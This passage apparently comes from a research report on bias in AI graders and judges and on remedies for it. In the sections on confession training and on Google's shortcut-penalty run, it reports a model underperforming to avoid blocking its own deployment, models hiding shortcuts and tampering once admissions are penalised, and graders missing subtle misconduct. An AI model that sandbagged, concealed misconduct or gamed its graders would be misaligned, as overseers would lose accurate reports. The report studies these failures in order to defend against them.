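The grader can therefore be quite easy to fool, as long as it is better still at recognising a true confession.

Barak and colleagues also compared a model's reports from before and after a newer training run. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly accurate before training and changed little. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective because of the bad behaviour. The exception was a test in which the model had reason to underperform because a high score would stop its deployment. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid blocking its deployment. These were borderline cases, but they suggest that a model may be more likely to admit what it did than to explain why.

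### Whether the confession grader is biased

Keeping the two rewards separate protects the main answer's reward from the confession, but it doesn't guarantee that the confession's own grader is fair. That grader reads a report of misconduct and should score only its accuracy. Some of the judges in the methamphetamine case failed at the same kind of task, because a protected admission still influenced the sentence.

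If the grader gave lower scores to all reports on bad answers, the bias would be an offset, and comparing several reports on the same answer would cancel it. If it gave an accurate report a lower score because of what the report revealed, the bias would be an interaction, and the model would be rewarded for leaving things out. Neither OpenAI's original account nor the follow-up by Barak and colleagues includes a test for such an interaction, and there seems to be no published test elsewhere.

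Confessions became almost universal in the weak-grader experiment, which is indirect evidence that any penalty for the content of a confession was small. But the misconduct in that experiment was minor, a wrong word count. A direct test would take many answers, with misconduct ranging from a formatting error to sabotage, and have the grader compare an accurate report on each answer with a false denial. If the grader's preference for the accurate report shrank as the misconduct became more serious, even though the evidence was equally clear, the grader would be penalising the content of the confession.

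Developers could also accidentally bring back the penalty for confessing. If they used confessions to find cheating and then deleted those episodes from the training data, only the cheating that the model hid would be reinforced. Training would again favour hiding it, even though the rewards were still formally separate. Using the confessions to fix the faulty task for every run would avoid this.

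### Doubts about what the results show

A researcher at Anthropic who has worked on similar training doubted that OpenAI's training had made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and nothing in the training tasks clearly encouraged it to lie in a confession, so there may have been no dishonesty to correct. The confessions may have improved because the model reported more thoroughly. In Anthropic's own experiments, training a channel reserved for honest statements worked no better than training the assistant to be honest in general.

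OpenAI's researchers agreed with part of this. When they checked the untrained model's failed confessions, they found no intentional omissions, so blatant lying was rare from the start. They replied that the improvement went beyond scoring well with the training grader, because the tests used a different judge, which checked for the specific misconduct in each task. But they noticed that the training grader tended to give longer confessions higher scores, and a longer confession has more chances to mention that misconduct.

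They also pointed to the weak-grader experiment, where the model learned to cheat without anyone training it to and its confessions still improved. That result is disputed because the experiment lacked a control, the same training run without the confession reward. The Anthropic researcher suspected that confessions might improve anyway as a model learns more about how it cheats. OpenAI's researchers expected no improvement without the reward, but had not run the comparison. Until someone does, the experiment shows that confessions can stay honest during training that encourages cheating, but not that confession training kept them honest.

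A separate objection is that a grader may reward concealment more than honesty when misconduct is hard to verify. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the grader would notice only 0.1% of the time. If the model reports a few minor faults and leaves out the tampering, the grader accepts the report 99.9% of the time. If the model describes the tampering, there may be a 5% chance that the grader misunderstands and marks the report as inaccurate, so the honest report is accepted only 95% of the time.

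This is also where a biased grader would do the most harm. If $d$ is the average reward that an honest report loses because of what it reveals, the condition for honesty becomes

$$p_h - d > p_f$$

With an obvious trick, $p_h$ might be 0.95 and $p_f$ 0.5, and honesty would keep its advantage under any penalty below 0.45. With a subtler trick, $p_f$ might be 0.9, and a penalty of 0.05 would remove that advantage. A grader could therefore seem fair in tests with blatant misconduct and still teach a model to hide subtle misconduct.

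In reply, the researchers said they were considering giving the grader more computing power than the model it grades and heavily penalising confessions that leave out tampering. In the example above, if an accepted report earns 1 point and the grader detects the omission once in a thousand times, honesty earns more on average only when the penalty exceeds 49 points. Another proposal was a bonus for accurately confessing to something serious, which would reward honesty directly. Developers could also plant subtle opportunities to cheat in training and tell the grader what to look for, but a model that recognised these set-ups might be honest only in them.

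### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google has described a case where a reward punished open discussion of misconduct. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The training run was small and not part of any production model.

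During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But the model did not take fewer shortcuts, and features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the amount of discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

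The 61% fall is in how often certain words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model mentioned. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

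This is the closest available evidence of what happens when a grader penalises a model for an admission. As in the example with four answers, the penalty made misconduct score lower when the model admitted it than when it kept quiet, and unadmitted misconduct became more common. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training favours whatever scores better.

This run is a weaker parallel to penalising a model for irrelevant past behaviour. The model took the shortcuts in the work being graded, so it was right to penalise them. The mistake was to penalise the model for discussing them too. Also, nobody had asked the model to use its reasoning to report on its behaviour. The run therefore supports OpenAI's decision to keep the reward for the main answer separate from the confession, but it didn't test a grader that marks down a sound new answer after reading about an old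 offence.

Google now tries to avoid this kind of pressure. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning remains useful for detecting misconduct. The tradeoff is that a developer who follows this policy has fewer chances to punish bad behaviour.

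## Instructions, reasoning and withholding the information

A developer can reduce the effect of information about past behaviour without retraining the grader. The smallest change is to add a sentence telling the grader to ignore the information, and the largest is to delete it before the grader sees it. Instructions are easy to add but have had mixed results in tests. Deleted information can't affect the grade, but the grader also loses any help the history would have given.

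### Telling the grader to ignore it

Grader prompts often already include instructions to ignore irrelevant information. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used several while training a language model to follow a written set of rules. The prompt for one judge, which had to identify which of two options the model preferred, included the line "Judge only what the response says." Another judge classified the model's reason for a choice and could use the earlier exchange "only to understand what that answer refers to". The second wording suits conversations better, since a reply often makes no sense without the earlier turns. The judge that supplied the training reward was not given the model's private reasoning, so an admission in that reasoning could not directly affect the model's score.

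Those prompts show how AI judges are instructed, but not whether they comply. Llama Guard's prompt tells it to assess only the last message, yet in the experiment by Tasawong and colleagues, seeing a harmful request still made it flag more safe replies. Jurors also only partly follow instructions to disregard evidence.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a blunter warning, instructing GPT-4.1 to grade by the rubric alone and to "disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata". They tried it on one summary, which GPT-4.1 graded 100 times without metadata and 400 times with metadata, using four earlier scores from 1.0 to 3.9. They also tested an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring.

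| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning did not reduce the shift. It raised the score with metadata from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the score without metadata even more, although there was nothing to disregard in that case. A developer who compared only the two scores with metadata would wrongly think the warning had removed about half the penalty.

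The warning changed how the penalty was spread across drafts. Under the plain prompt, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each point of earlier score. On a straight-line fit, a draft with an earlier score of 1.0 lost about 0.8 points, while one with a 3.9 lost almost nothing. Under the warning, both lost a little under half a point. GPT-4.1 had stopped using the value of the earlier score but still marked drafts down for having one. This helped the drafts with the lowest earlier scores and hurt those that had narrowly fallen short.

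The warning did better on the messaging data, where the metadata included a wrong label for each of the 441 items. Adding up the published results for the two groups of items gives these totals:

| Prompt | Correct without labels | Correct with wrong labels | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |
| Step by step | 231 | 187 | 44 |

Most of the improvement came from the 219 items that the old classifier had got right. On these, the wrong labels did not change the warned judge's accuracy but lowered the unwarned judge's by 7.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two prompts runs from 1.8 to 13.7 points, so the warning probably helped. When shown the labels, the warned judge got about as many items right as the unwarned judge did without them.

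These two tests don't show whether warnings work in general. Both used the same model, and the warning failed in a test with one summary and worked in a test with one company's messages.

### What a warning discards

Every label in the messaging test was wrong, so the test can't show whether a warning also makes a judge ignore correct labels. *Grounded but Not Immune* can, because its notes were true whenever the judge had been wrong. The researchers tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

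- A one-line warning told the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial, and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- A checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements itself and cite an observed piece of evidence for each.
- A short guide, distilled from the judge's past runs, advised it to verify claims and keep to the literal requirements.
- A second pass, without tools, overturned a "fail" verdict that didn't cite a specific observed failure.

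| Remedy | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Guide from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The two remedies that prevented the most harm also lost the most help. The checklist prevented only 2 points of harm and lost 11 points of help. The second pass hardly changed anything, perhaps because a judge that has reinterpreted its evidence to fit the note can usually cite something to support its verdict. The second pass audited only failures, so it couldn't catch a false claim of success. The researchers wrote the warning and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so both might work less well against an unexpected signal.

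Whether to delete the notes, add the warning or do neither depends on how often the notes are true. For a judge that is right 70% of the time and has the flip rates in the table, a break-even calculation like the earlier one shows that deleting the notes is best when fewer than 49% of them are true. Between 49% and 63%, it is best to keep the notes and add the warning. Above 63%, it is best to keep the notes without the warning, because the warning would prevent too many good corrections. Notes from a careful human reviewer are presumably true more than 63% of the time, but those from a crude automated check may not be.

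The researchers therefore argue for calibration, in which the judge accepts an earlier verdict only when its own investigation supports it. They found that about a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation prompted by the note, and a good remedy would keep those. None of the four remedies kept the helpful flips while removing most of the harmful ones.

### Asking for more reasoning

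Telling the judge to analyse step by step made the shift on the summary about 48% larger, because the score without metadata went up while the score with it stayed the same. The judge relied more on the earlier score. Its own score rose by about 0.51 for each point of the earlier one, almost double the rate under the plain prompt. On the messaging data, the instruction improved accuracy when there were no labels, but wrong labels still reduced the number of correct answers by about as much as before. In the summary test, the instruction used 18% more tokens than the plain prompt, compared with 6% more for the warning.

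Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security risk of code patches. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce its leniency towards its own patches, though the bias did weaken in some cases. The researchers think this may be because the conversation then looked less like the model's own output.

Thinking clearly reduced the influence of past decisions in only one experiment, in which Yao and colleagues tested 34 close-call requests under invented policies. Changing the decisions recorded on past cases moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 55.1 points without thinking and by 37.5 points with it. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but thinking also made the model much stricter. Without any past cases, it approved 25.0% of the requests with thinking and 54.4% without. Recorded decisions have the most influence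 on close calls, and the researchers had chosen requests that were close calls for the model without thinking. Probably fewer of them were close calls with thinking, which could explain the smaller effect. To test whether thinking itself reduces the influence of past decisions, the researchers would need a new set of requests that are close calls for the model with thinking.

In all three studies, a substantial bias remained after more reasoning, and it is unclear whether reasoning reduces it at all. This fits the finding that Claude judges often reached the right conclusion but then deferred to the expert's note. More time to investigate doesn't help in those cases, because the judge has already found the answer.

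### Reordering a batch or starting a new conversation

When one conversation contains many items, a developer can alternate those likely to pass with those likely to fail. Temkit compared this balanced order with the sorted order described earlier, and the steady rise in "no" answers disappeared with the balanced order.

That is weak evidence for balancing, because alternating good and bad items removes such a trend however the model behaves. The overall difference from fresh conversations was also larger in the balanced order (d = −0.46) than in the sorted one (d = −0.07). Temkit interprets this as a general shift towards "no", but the signs in the paper leave the direction uncertain, as in its main experiment.

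Temkit's main recommendation is to use a fresh conversation for each item, so that other items cannot influence the verdict. This costs more because requests can no longer reuse the cached text of a shared conversation. If that is too expensive, Temkit suggests using fresh conversations only for items where the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are both substantial, since history affected uncertain items about twice as much as others. This would miss some items, because the history can make an uncertain verdict look certain.

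A fresh context is also the best-supported remedy for an agent that reviews its own work, because GPT-5 rated its own patches more accurately that way. Khullar and colleagues note that a developer can copy the action and the transcript into the new context, so the grader need not lose any information. However, the developer loses the savings from reusing the agent's cached computation. Developers have little need to hide who wrote the patch, because stating the author hardly changed the ratings.

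### Re-deciding stored labels

Some graders need past cases to apply a policy consistently, so a fresh context with no precedents would make them worse. Yao and colleagues tried correcting the precedents instead. They built a store of 468 past cases and reversed the recorded decision on a quarter of them, chosen either at random or because a keyword search was most likely to find them. For each of 34 requests, the search fetched three past cases. A verifier model then decided each case again from its facts, without seeing the recorded decision, and the new decision replaced the recorded one.

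The next table shows how many points DeepSeek's decisions on the new requests moved toward the reversed labels, compared with its decisions when the stored labels were correct. The last column shows its accuracy on 44 other cases that the written rules settle, when the store contained random errors.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors on likely matches | Accuracy on rule cases |
|---|---|---|---|
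| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7% |
| Stored labels, plus an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| Stored labels, majority of four runs | 17.6 | 43.1 | 97.7% |
| Facts of the past cases, no labels | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| Labels re-decided by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 | 97.0% |
| Labels re-decided by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 96.2% |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

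Replacing the labels worked much better than leaving them in view and telling DeepSeek to check them. The instruction helped somewhat when the errors were random, but not when they were on the likely matches. Taking the majority of four runs didn't help because every run had the same bias.

The 16.7 points in the row with no labels can't come from wrong labels, because DeepSeek saw no labels there. They are measured against decisions made next to correct labels. Correct labels also influence the model, and deleting them removes that influence. Re-deciding therefore gives the model better past decisions to conform to, but doesn't stop it from conforming. The contrast with the facts of the past cases is a separate effect, which correcting labels doesn't address.

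Verifiers also make mistakes. The researchers aimed to cut a stricter measure, which counts those mistakes, by at least 70% when the stored labels contained random errors. The estimated cuts were only 31% to 50%, and all of them could be due to chance. Even when every stored label was correct, 22% to 30% of decisions changed after re-checking, compared with 15% when the researchers repeated the run. Re-checking a clean archive could therefore do more harm than good. The verifiers' job may also have been easier than it would be in a company, because DeepSeek had already decided most of the cases the intended way twice.

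Checking every fetched case takes three extra calls per request. To reduce the number of calls, the researchers also tested a version in which one call screens all three cases and only the uncertain or closest matches get a separate check. Its results were similar. A company with a stable policy could also re-decide each stored case once and keep the answer.

### Deleting scores and records

If a developer deletes a signal, the grader automatically satisfies the invariance condition for it. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant metadata where possible, and their grades without metadata show how the judge scores when it is absent. But the item itself can still reveal the history. A revised answer may begin "I have corrected the errors from my last attempt", which gives the grader nearly as much information as the deleted line.

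Deleting information causes errors when the grader needs it. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *LongRM* that a reward model must often check whether an answer is consistent with a long context, such as an agent's research history. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent found what it cites.

A long context can itself reduce accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested four generative reward models, which compare two answers and explain their choice in text. Most did well with less than 1,000 tokens of context, but at about 4,000 tokens all fell below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones can probably handle much longer inputs.

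Tang and colleagues needed reliable judgements for training data, so they cut the long context down to the relevant passages and had a strong model judge from those. A developer could do the same when grading. But whatever selects the passages might keep a conviction or an old failure because it looks important, so the developer should first exclude forbidden information by rule.

For written policies, it is safer to give the grader only the conclusion it needs to apply the rule. Suppose a shop's policy denies refunds to accounts banned for cheating, and a customer's file also records two rude messages to staff. A separate program can check for a ban and give the grader only the line "not banned for cheating on this game", so the grader can apply the rule without reading the messages. This works poorly for discretionary decisions, because the developer has to know in advance which facts are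 relevant.

### Judging blind before revealing the history

A developer who can't tell in advance whether the history matters could split the grading into two stages. The grader first judges the item without the history, and the software saves the verdict. The grader then sees the history and may change its verdict only if it gives a specific reason that someone could check in the current item.

The experiments above did not test this proposal. The second pass in *Grounded but Not Immune* differs from it because the judge had seen the note before giving its first verdict. Requiring a reason may not restrain the grader much, since judges readily found new justifications when someone challenged their verdicts. It would be safer to have another grader, which hasn't seen the history, check whether the reason is true.

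The saved verdicts would be useful even if the second stage worked badly. On items with known answers, the developer could count how many correct verdicts the grader overturned after seeing the history and how many wrong ones it fixed, then decide whether to keep showing the history. The second stage requires an extra call for every item that has a history.

Software could also combine the evidence itself. In the database example, the judge was 99% confident of success before it read the expert's note of failure. Suppose such an expert is right 90% of the time for both good and bad work, and makes mistakes independently of the judge. The note should then divide the odds of success by nine:

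$$\frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{11}{1}$$

The combined probability of success is about 92%, so the work still passes, though the disagreement may justify checking it again. This calculation works only if the judge's confidence is roughly accurate and the developer knows how reliable the expert is.

### Choosing a remedy for revised answers

Suppose GPT-4.1 grades customer-service answers written by another model. Answers that score at least 4.0 go to the customer, and the rest go back for revision. When GPT-4.1 grades a revised answer, its prompt also includes "Attempt 2. Prior score: 2.5. The refund deadline is wrong."

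The grader has to decide whether the current answer meets the rubric, and the old score is for a different text. The developer should delete the old score and the attempt number from the grader's prompt, and grade the revision in a new conversation. The software can still track the attempt number without showing it to the grader, for example to stop the loop after five tries.

A warning would be a poor substitute for withholding the metadata. In the summary test, the average score was 3.82 with the metadata, 4.04 with the metadata and a warning, and 4.25 without the metadata. The warning brought the average above the pass mark, but it also raised scores without metadata by a quarter of a point, so more first drafts would pass if the developer put it in every prompt. It also removed the advantage of a near miss, and near misses may be common in a revision loop.

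The comment about the deadline states a fault that the revision may have fixed, but without the comment the judge might overlook the same error again. The developer can reword it as "Check the refund deadline against the policy", since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less influenced by requests to check something than by claims that it was wrong. If deadlines are a common problem, the check belongs in the rubric for every draft, so that revised answers aren't graded more strictly than new ones.

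Averaging the old and new scores would be a mistake here, even if the old one came from a trusted human reviewer. Every old score in a revision loop is a failing one, so averaging would lower the score of every revision, including those that fixed the problem. The reviewer's score is more useful for choosing which revisions a person should look at again, such as those that pass the blind grading but leave the criticised passage unchanged.

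Before switching, the developer should grade a few hundred revised answers with both prompts and compare the results with human verdicts. Wrong rejections should fall. If wrong approvals rise by more than the company can accept, the old comments were helping the grader catch faults that it misses without them, and the developer should identify those faults and add them to the rubric.

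## Training graders to ignore the information

Training can change how much weight a grader gives to past behaviour, whereas instructions leave the grader itself unchanged. In each of the methods below, the developer trains the grader on many cases in which an irrelevant signal varies but the correct verdict stays the same. A grader that relies on the signal makes mistakes on these cases, and training corrects them.

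No published experiment seems to have trained a grader to ignore convictions, earlier harmful requests, confessions or other records of misconduct. Existing studies train graders to ignore other signals, such as an answer's length, flattery, the author's identity and claims about what most people prefer. It is therefore an inference that the same training would work for past misconduct.

### Adding wrong answers that carry the signal

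Zhou and colleagues, who built the test suite JudgeBiasBench, also trained judges to resist the biases it measures. They started from ordinary preference data, where each question has a better and a worse answer. For biases about style or identity, they had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that looked plausible, contained a subtle error and prominently displayed the style or identity cue. For the other biases, they changed the order of the answers or the surrounding text. GPT-4o then checked whether the original better answer was still the best, and the researchers discarded the cases where it wasn't.

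The judges, which write out their reasons, were trained in two stages. Each judge first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. It then trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO), earning 1 point for a correct verdict and losing half a point for an answer in the wrong format.

Reward models only output a score, so they needed a different method. Zhou and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

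$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,r^+)/T}}{e^{s(q,r^+)/T} + e^{s(q,r^-)/T} + \sum_i e^{s(q,\tilde r_i)/T}}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $q$ the question, $r^+$ the better answer, $r^-$ the ordinary worse answer, $\tilde r_i$ the wrong answers that carry a signal, and $T$ a constant that scales the scores. Suppose $T$ is 1, the better answer scores 2, the ordinary worse one scores 0, and a wrong answer with an impressive fake citation also scores 2. The loss is 0.76. If the answer with the citation scores 0 instead, the loss drops to 0.24, so training pushes that score down.

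The table compares this training with standard training on the same kind of preference data.

| Grader | Training | Correct without the signal | Correct with the signal | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written judge, Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | With signals | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| | With signals | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
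| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| | With signals | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The harmful flip rate fell by about 48% for the written judge and by 63% and 70% for the two reward models. Accuracy also fell slightly, by 2.6 to 4.0 points, on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, while results on three other general benchmarks were mixed. For the written judge, one pair with a signal for every four ordinary pairs was enough. Using equal numbers didn't reduce the harmful flip rate any further and lowered agreement with human preferences on another benchmark, RMB, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

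However, the two accuracy columns show that all three trained graders were 5 to 7 points more accurate with the signal than without it, whereas a grader that ignored the signal would be about equally accurate either way. In most of the tests, the signal is on the worse answer, and in the training data the style signals were only on wrong answers. The graders may have learned that the signal marks a wrong answer, a new bias in the opposite direction. Or the rewritten test pairs may have been easier for some other reason. Putting the signal on the better answer would show which explanation is right.

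*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a model that generates explanations of what a reward model responds to. The researchers pick out the features that have nothing to do with quality, rewrite rejected answers to include them, and fine-tune the reward model on the resulting pairs. This method could reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for, but it shares the weakness that the irrelevant feature appears only in the rejected answer.

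Training data that pairs past misconduct with only bad work or only good work would bias the grader. If bad histories appeared only with bad work, the grader would learn to penalise people with a record. It might learn to favour those people if a developer tried to offset an existing penalty by attaching bad histories only to good work.

### Teaching a reward model when to call a tie

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, uses ties to teach a reward model what doesn't matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) first ask a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while keeping everything else as similar as possible. These pairs have a clear winner, so they teach the reward model to respond to real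 differences in quality.

The tied pairs come from a simple trick. The researchers take two answers to one question and attach them both to an unrelated question. An accurate and an inaccurate account of photosynthesis are equally useless as answers to a question about train tickets, so the reward model should score them the same. If it still prefers one, perhaps for its length or formatting, the loss corrects it:

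$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{winner}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{tie}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's (the winner's minus the loser's in the first sum) and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ties. Srivastava and colleagues set it to 1. The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Before training, the researchers kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure.

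With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5% for a standard reward model, and from 81.2% to 87.8% for a version that reads both answers together. The second version beat an earlier method, RRM, on 21 of 23 tests that change an input without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text. Crome had not trained on any of those changes. But on the hardest chat questions, the standard reward model trained with Crome scored 3.3 points lower than RRM.

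The ties contributed to this. In an ablation, every version with tied pairs did better than the version with only winners and losers. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. Ties in which a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one in substance, but kept its original style, did best on the altered inputs.

Srivastava and colleagues did not test information about past behaviour, and their tied pairs wouldn't teach a reward model to ignore it. Both answers in a pair share the same question, so a history in the prompt would be the same for both and would never vary. A developer could adapt the method by tying one answer to itself under two histories. If $r$ is the reward, $x$ the question, $y$ the answer, and $m$ and $m'$ the histories, the difference in the tie loss becomes

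$$\Delta = r(x,m,y) - r(x,m',y)$$

This would also penalise a context offset, which comparisons under a single prompt can't detect. Training would still need the winner-and-loser pairs, because a grader that gave every response the same score would satisfy all the ties.

### Penalising dependence on the signal

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that works without counterfactual pairs. They reason that if a reward model ignores a signal, its output should be statistically independent of that signal, so answers with and without it should have the same spread of scores. They measure the gap between the two spreads with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

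$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\big)^2$$

In words, this looks for the smooth function $f$ whose average differs most between the two groups, $P$ and $Q$. If no function in the family $\mathcal{F}$ can separate them, the discrepancy is zero. The training loss adds it to the usual preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{a,b} \text{MMD}(P_a, P_b)$$

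A signal with two values, such as a clean or a bad record, gives two groups to compare. For a continuous signal such as length, the method sorts the answers into bins and compares every pair of bins. The paper describes the penalty as acting on the reward model's internal representation, but its final formula applies the penalty to the scores. An "unconditional" version compares all answers together, while a "conditional" version compares preferred answers with preferred ones and rejected answers with rejected ones.

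In the clearest test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. The researchers used the resulting reward models to train language models, and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of questions. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

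The conditional version could also reduce accuracy. On film reviews that mentioned music, acting or comedy, the model trained with it classified sentiment correctly 57.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary method and 88.0% for the unconditional penalty. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for this trade-off to future work. They also tested length and demographic details, but not records of misconduct. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a later method that also reduced the influence of flattery, but doesn't compare it with Wang and colleagues' method because the code for that isn't public.

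Independence is weaker than counterfactual invariance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if two answers score 7 and 5 without a history, and 5 and 7 with one, the penalty is zero because the same two scores occur in both cases, even though the history has reversed the ranking.

Independence can also be the wrong goal when real histories are related to quality. Suppose 90 of 100 patches from programmers with clean records are sound, compared with 60 of 100 from programmers who once planted a flaw. A perfect reviewer who never looked at the records would pass 90 and 60, so equal pass rates would require at least 30 wrong verdicts. Assigning the histories at random removes this problem, because the two groups then contain equally good work on average. The conditional version reduces it by mostly comparing sound patches with sound ones. But a developer who can assign histories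 at random can also build counterfactual pairs, which train the grader on the exact property it needs.

### A second model that reviews the verdict

Many judges are commercial models that their users can't retrain. Yang, Bao and colleagues (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, NeurIPS 2025) leave the judge unchanged and train a separate model to spot its biased verdicts.

To get training data, the researchers gave judges the same comparisons with and without a signal, and labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the signal but wrong with it. A stronger model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, ending in a yes or no on whether it was biased. The researchers kept the roughly 1,670 analyses whose answer matched the label and used them to fine-tune detectors of four sizes.

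In use, the judge gives a verdict, and the detector reads the case and the verdict. If the detector finds bias, the judge receives the detector's analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Across eight judges, the detector with 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by an average of 37.2 points when the correct answer was much shorter than the wrong one, 9.9 points when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer, and 8.5 points when the correct answer had a negative tone. Some of the 37.2-point gain may have little to do with bias, because those cases were school mathematics problems, which a reasoning model can often solve itself. The judge may have benefited from a second opinion on the answer. On two outside benchmarks, the same detector added only one to two points on average, although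 the largest one, with 14 billion parameters, added about five to eleven.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the detector that gave only a yes or no, without reasoning. It did well on the original test, but when they reversed the pattern so that the longer answer was always correct, it got every case wrong, apparently because it had learned that choosing a long answer is a sign of bias. The version that reasoned remained accurate. The reasoning also helped the judge, GPT-4o. When the wrong answer was longer, the judge's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only the detector's yes or no, and to 91.2% with the full analysis.

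The signals did not include past misconduct. The closest was the false claim of majority support, since it is an earlier verdict on the same work. A detector for misconduct would need to distinguish cases where a judge should have ignored a past record from cases where it was right to count it. The larger judges were also more likely to keep a verdict after the detector flagged it, so detecting the bias wouldn't always correct it.

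### Changing the judge's internal activations

A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can sometimes find a direction in them that corresponds to a particular behaviour. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions behind judges' biases.

They tested seven judges on 4,500 answers, adding positive and negative versions of seven signals. Two of the negative signals resemble a bad history: a note that only a small share of previous reviewers had rated the answer highly, and a note that its author was "a known extremist". The first lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 1.56 points on a ten-point scale, and the second lowered it by 0.94. Human annotators rated the answers as equivalent with and without the notes. Notes reporting favourable reviews also lowered Llama's scores, by 0.46 points,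 so part of the larger drop may come from adding any note about reviewers.

To find a bias direction, the researchers ran a judge on the same answer with and without a signal and compared the activations. They used cases where the signal had clearly changed the score. They then altered the activations at one layer while the judge was working:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. A positive $\alpha$ made the judge score a plain answer as if it carried the signal. A negative $\alpha$ brought the scores of answers that carried the signal back close to their original level. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The correction kept at least 80% of its effect on examples that the researchers had not used to find the direction.

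Intervening in the judge's activations reduced these biases for the three negative signals the researchers tested. They present the intervention as a way to study what causes the bias, not as a remedy. Using it as a remedy would require access to the judge's activations, which outside users of commercial models don't have. It would also require a separate direction for each signal, because a direction found for one bias had less than half the effect on another. A direction for past misconduct might exist, but nobody seems to have looked for one in a judge.

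The judge may well represent a criminal record similarly whether or not the rules allow it to count. Subtracting such a direction could therefore weaken the record's influence even when it is allowed to count, so the developer would have to decide separately when to apply the correction.

A less intrusive use of the bias directions is to monitor the activations. Xu and colleagues could predict which scores a signal would lower by measuring how far the activations lay along these directions. On three benchmarks that they hadn't used in training, the area under the ROC curve was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A developer could send the flagged cases to a person or a second judge.

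### An example training set

Suppose a games shop wants to train a model to decide refund requests. Its policy allows a refund within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played for less than two hours, unless the shop has banned the account for cheating in that game. Nothing else in the account's history counts. The developer writes two requests and combines each with five histories.

| Request | Account history | Correct verdict |
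|---|---|---|
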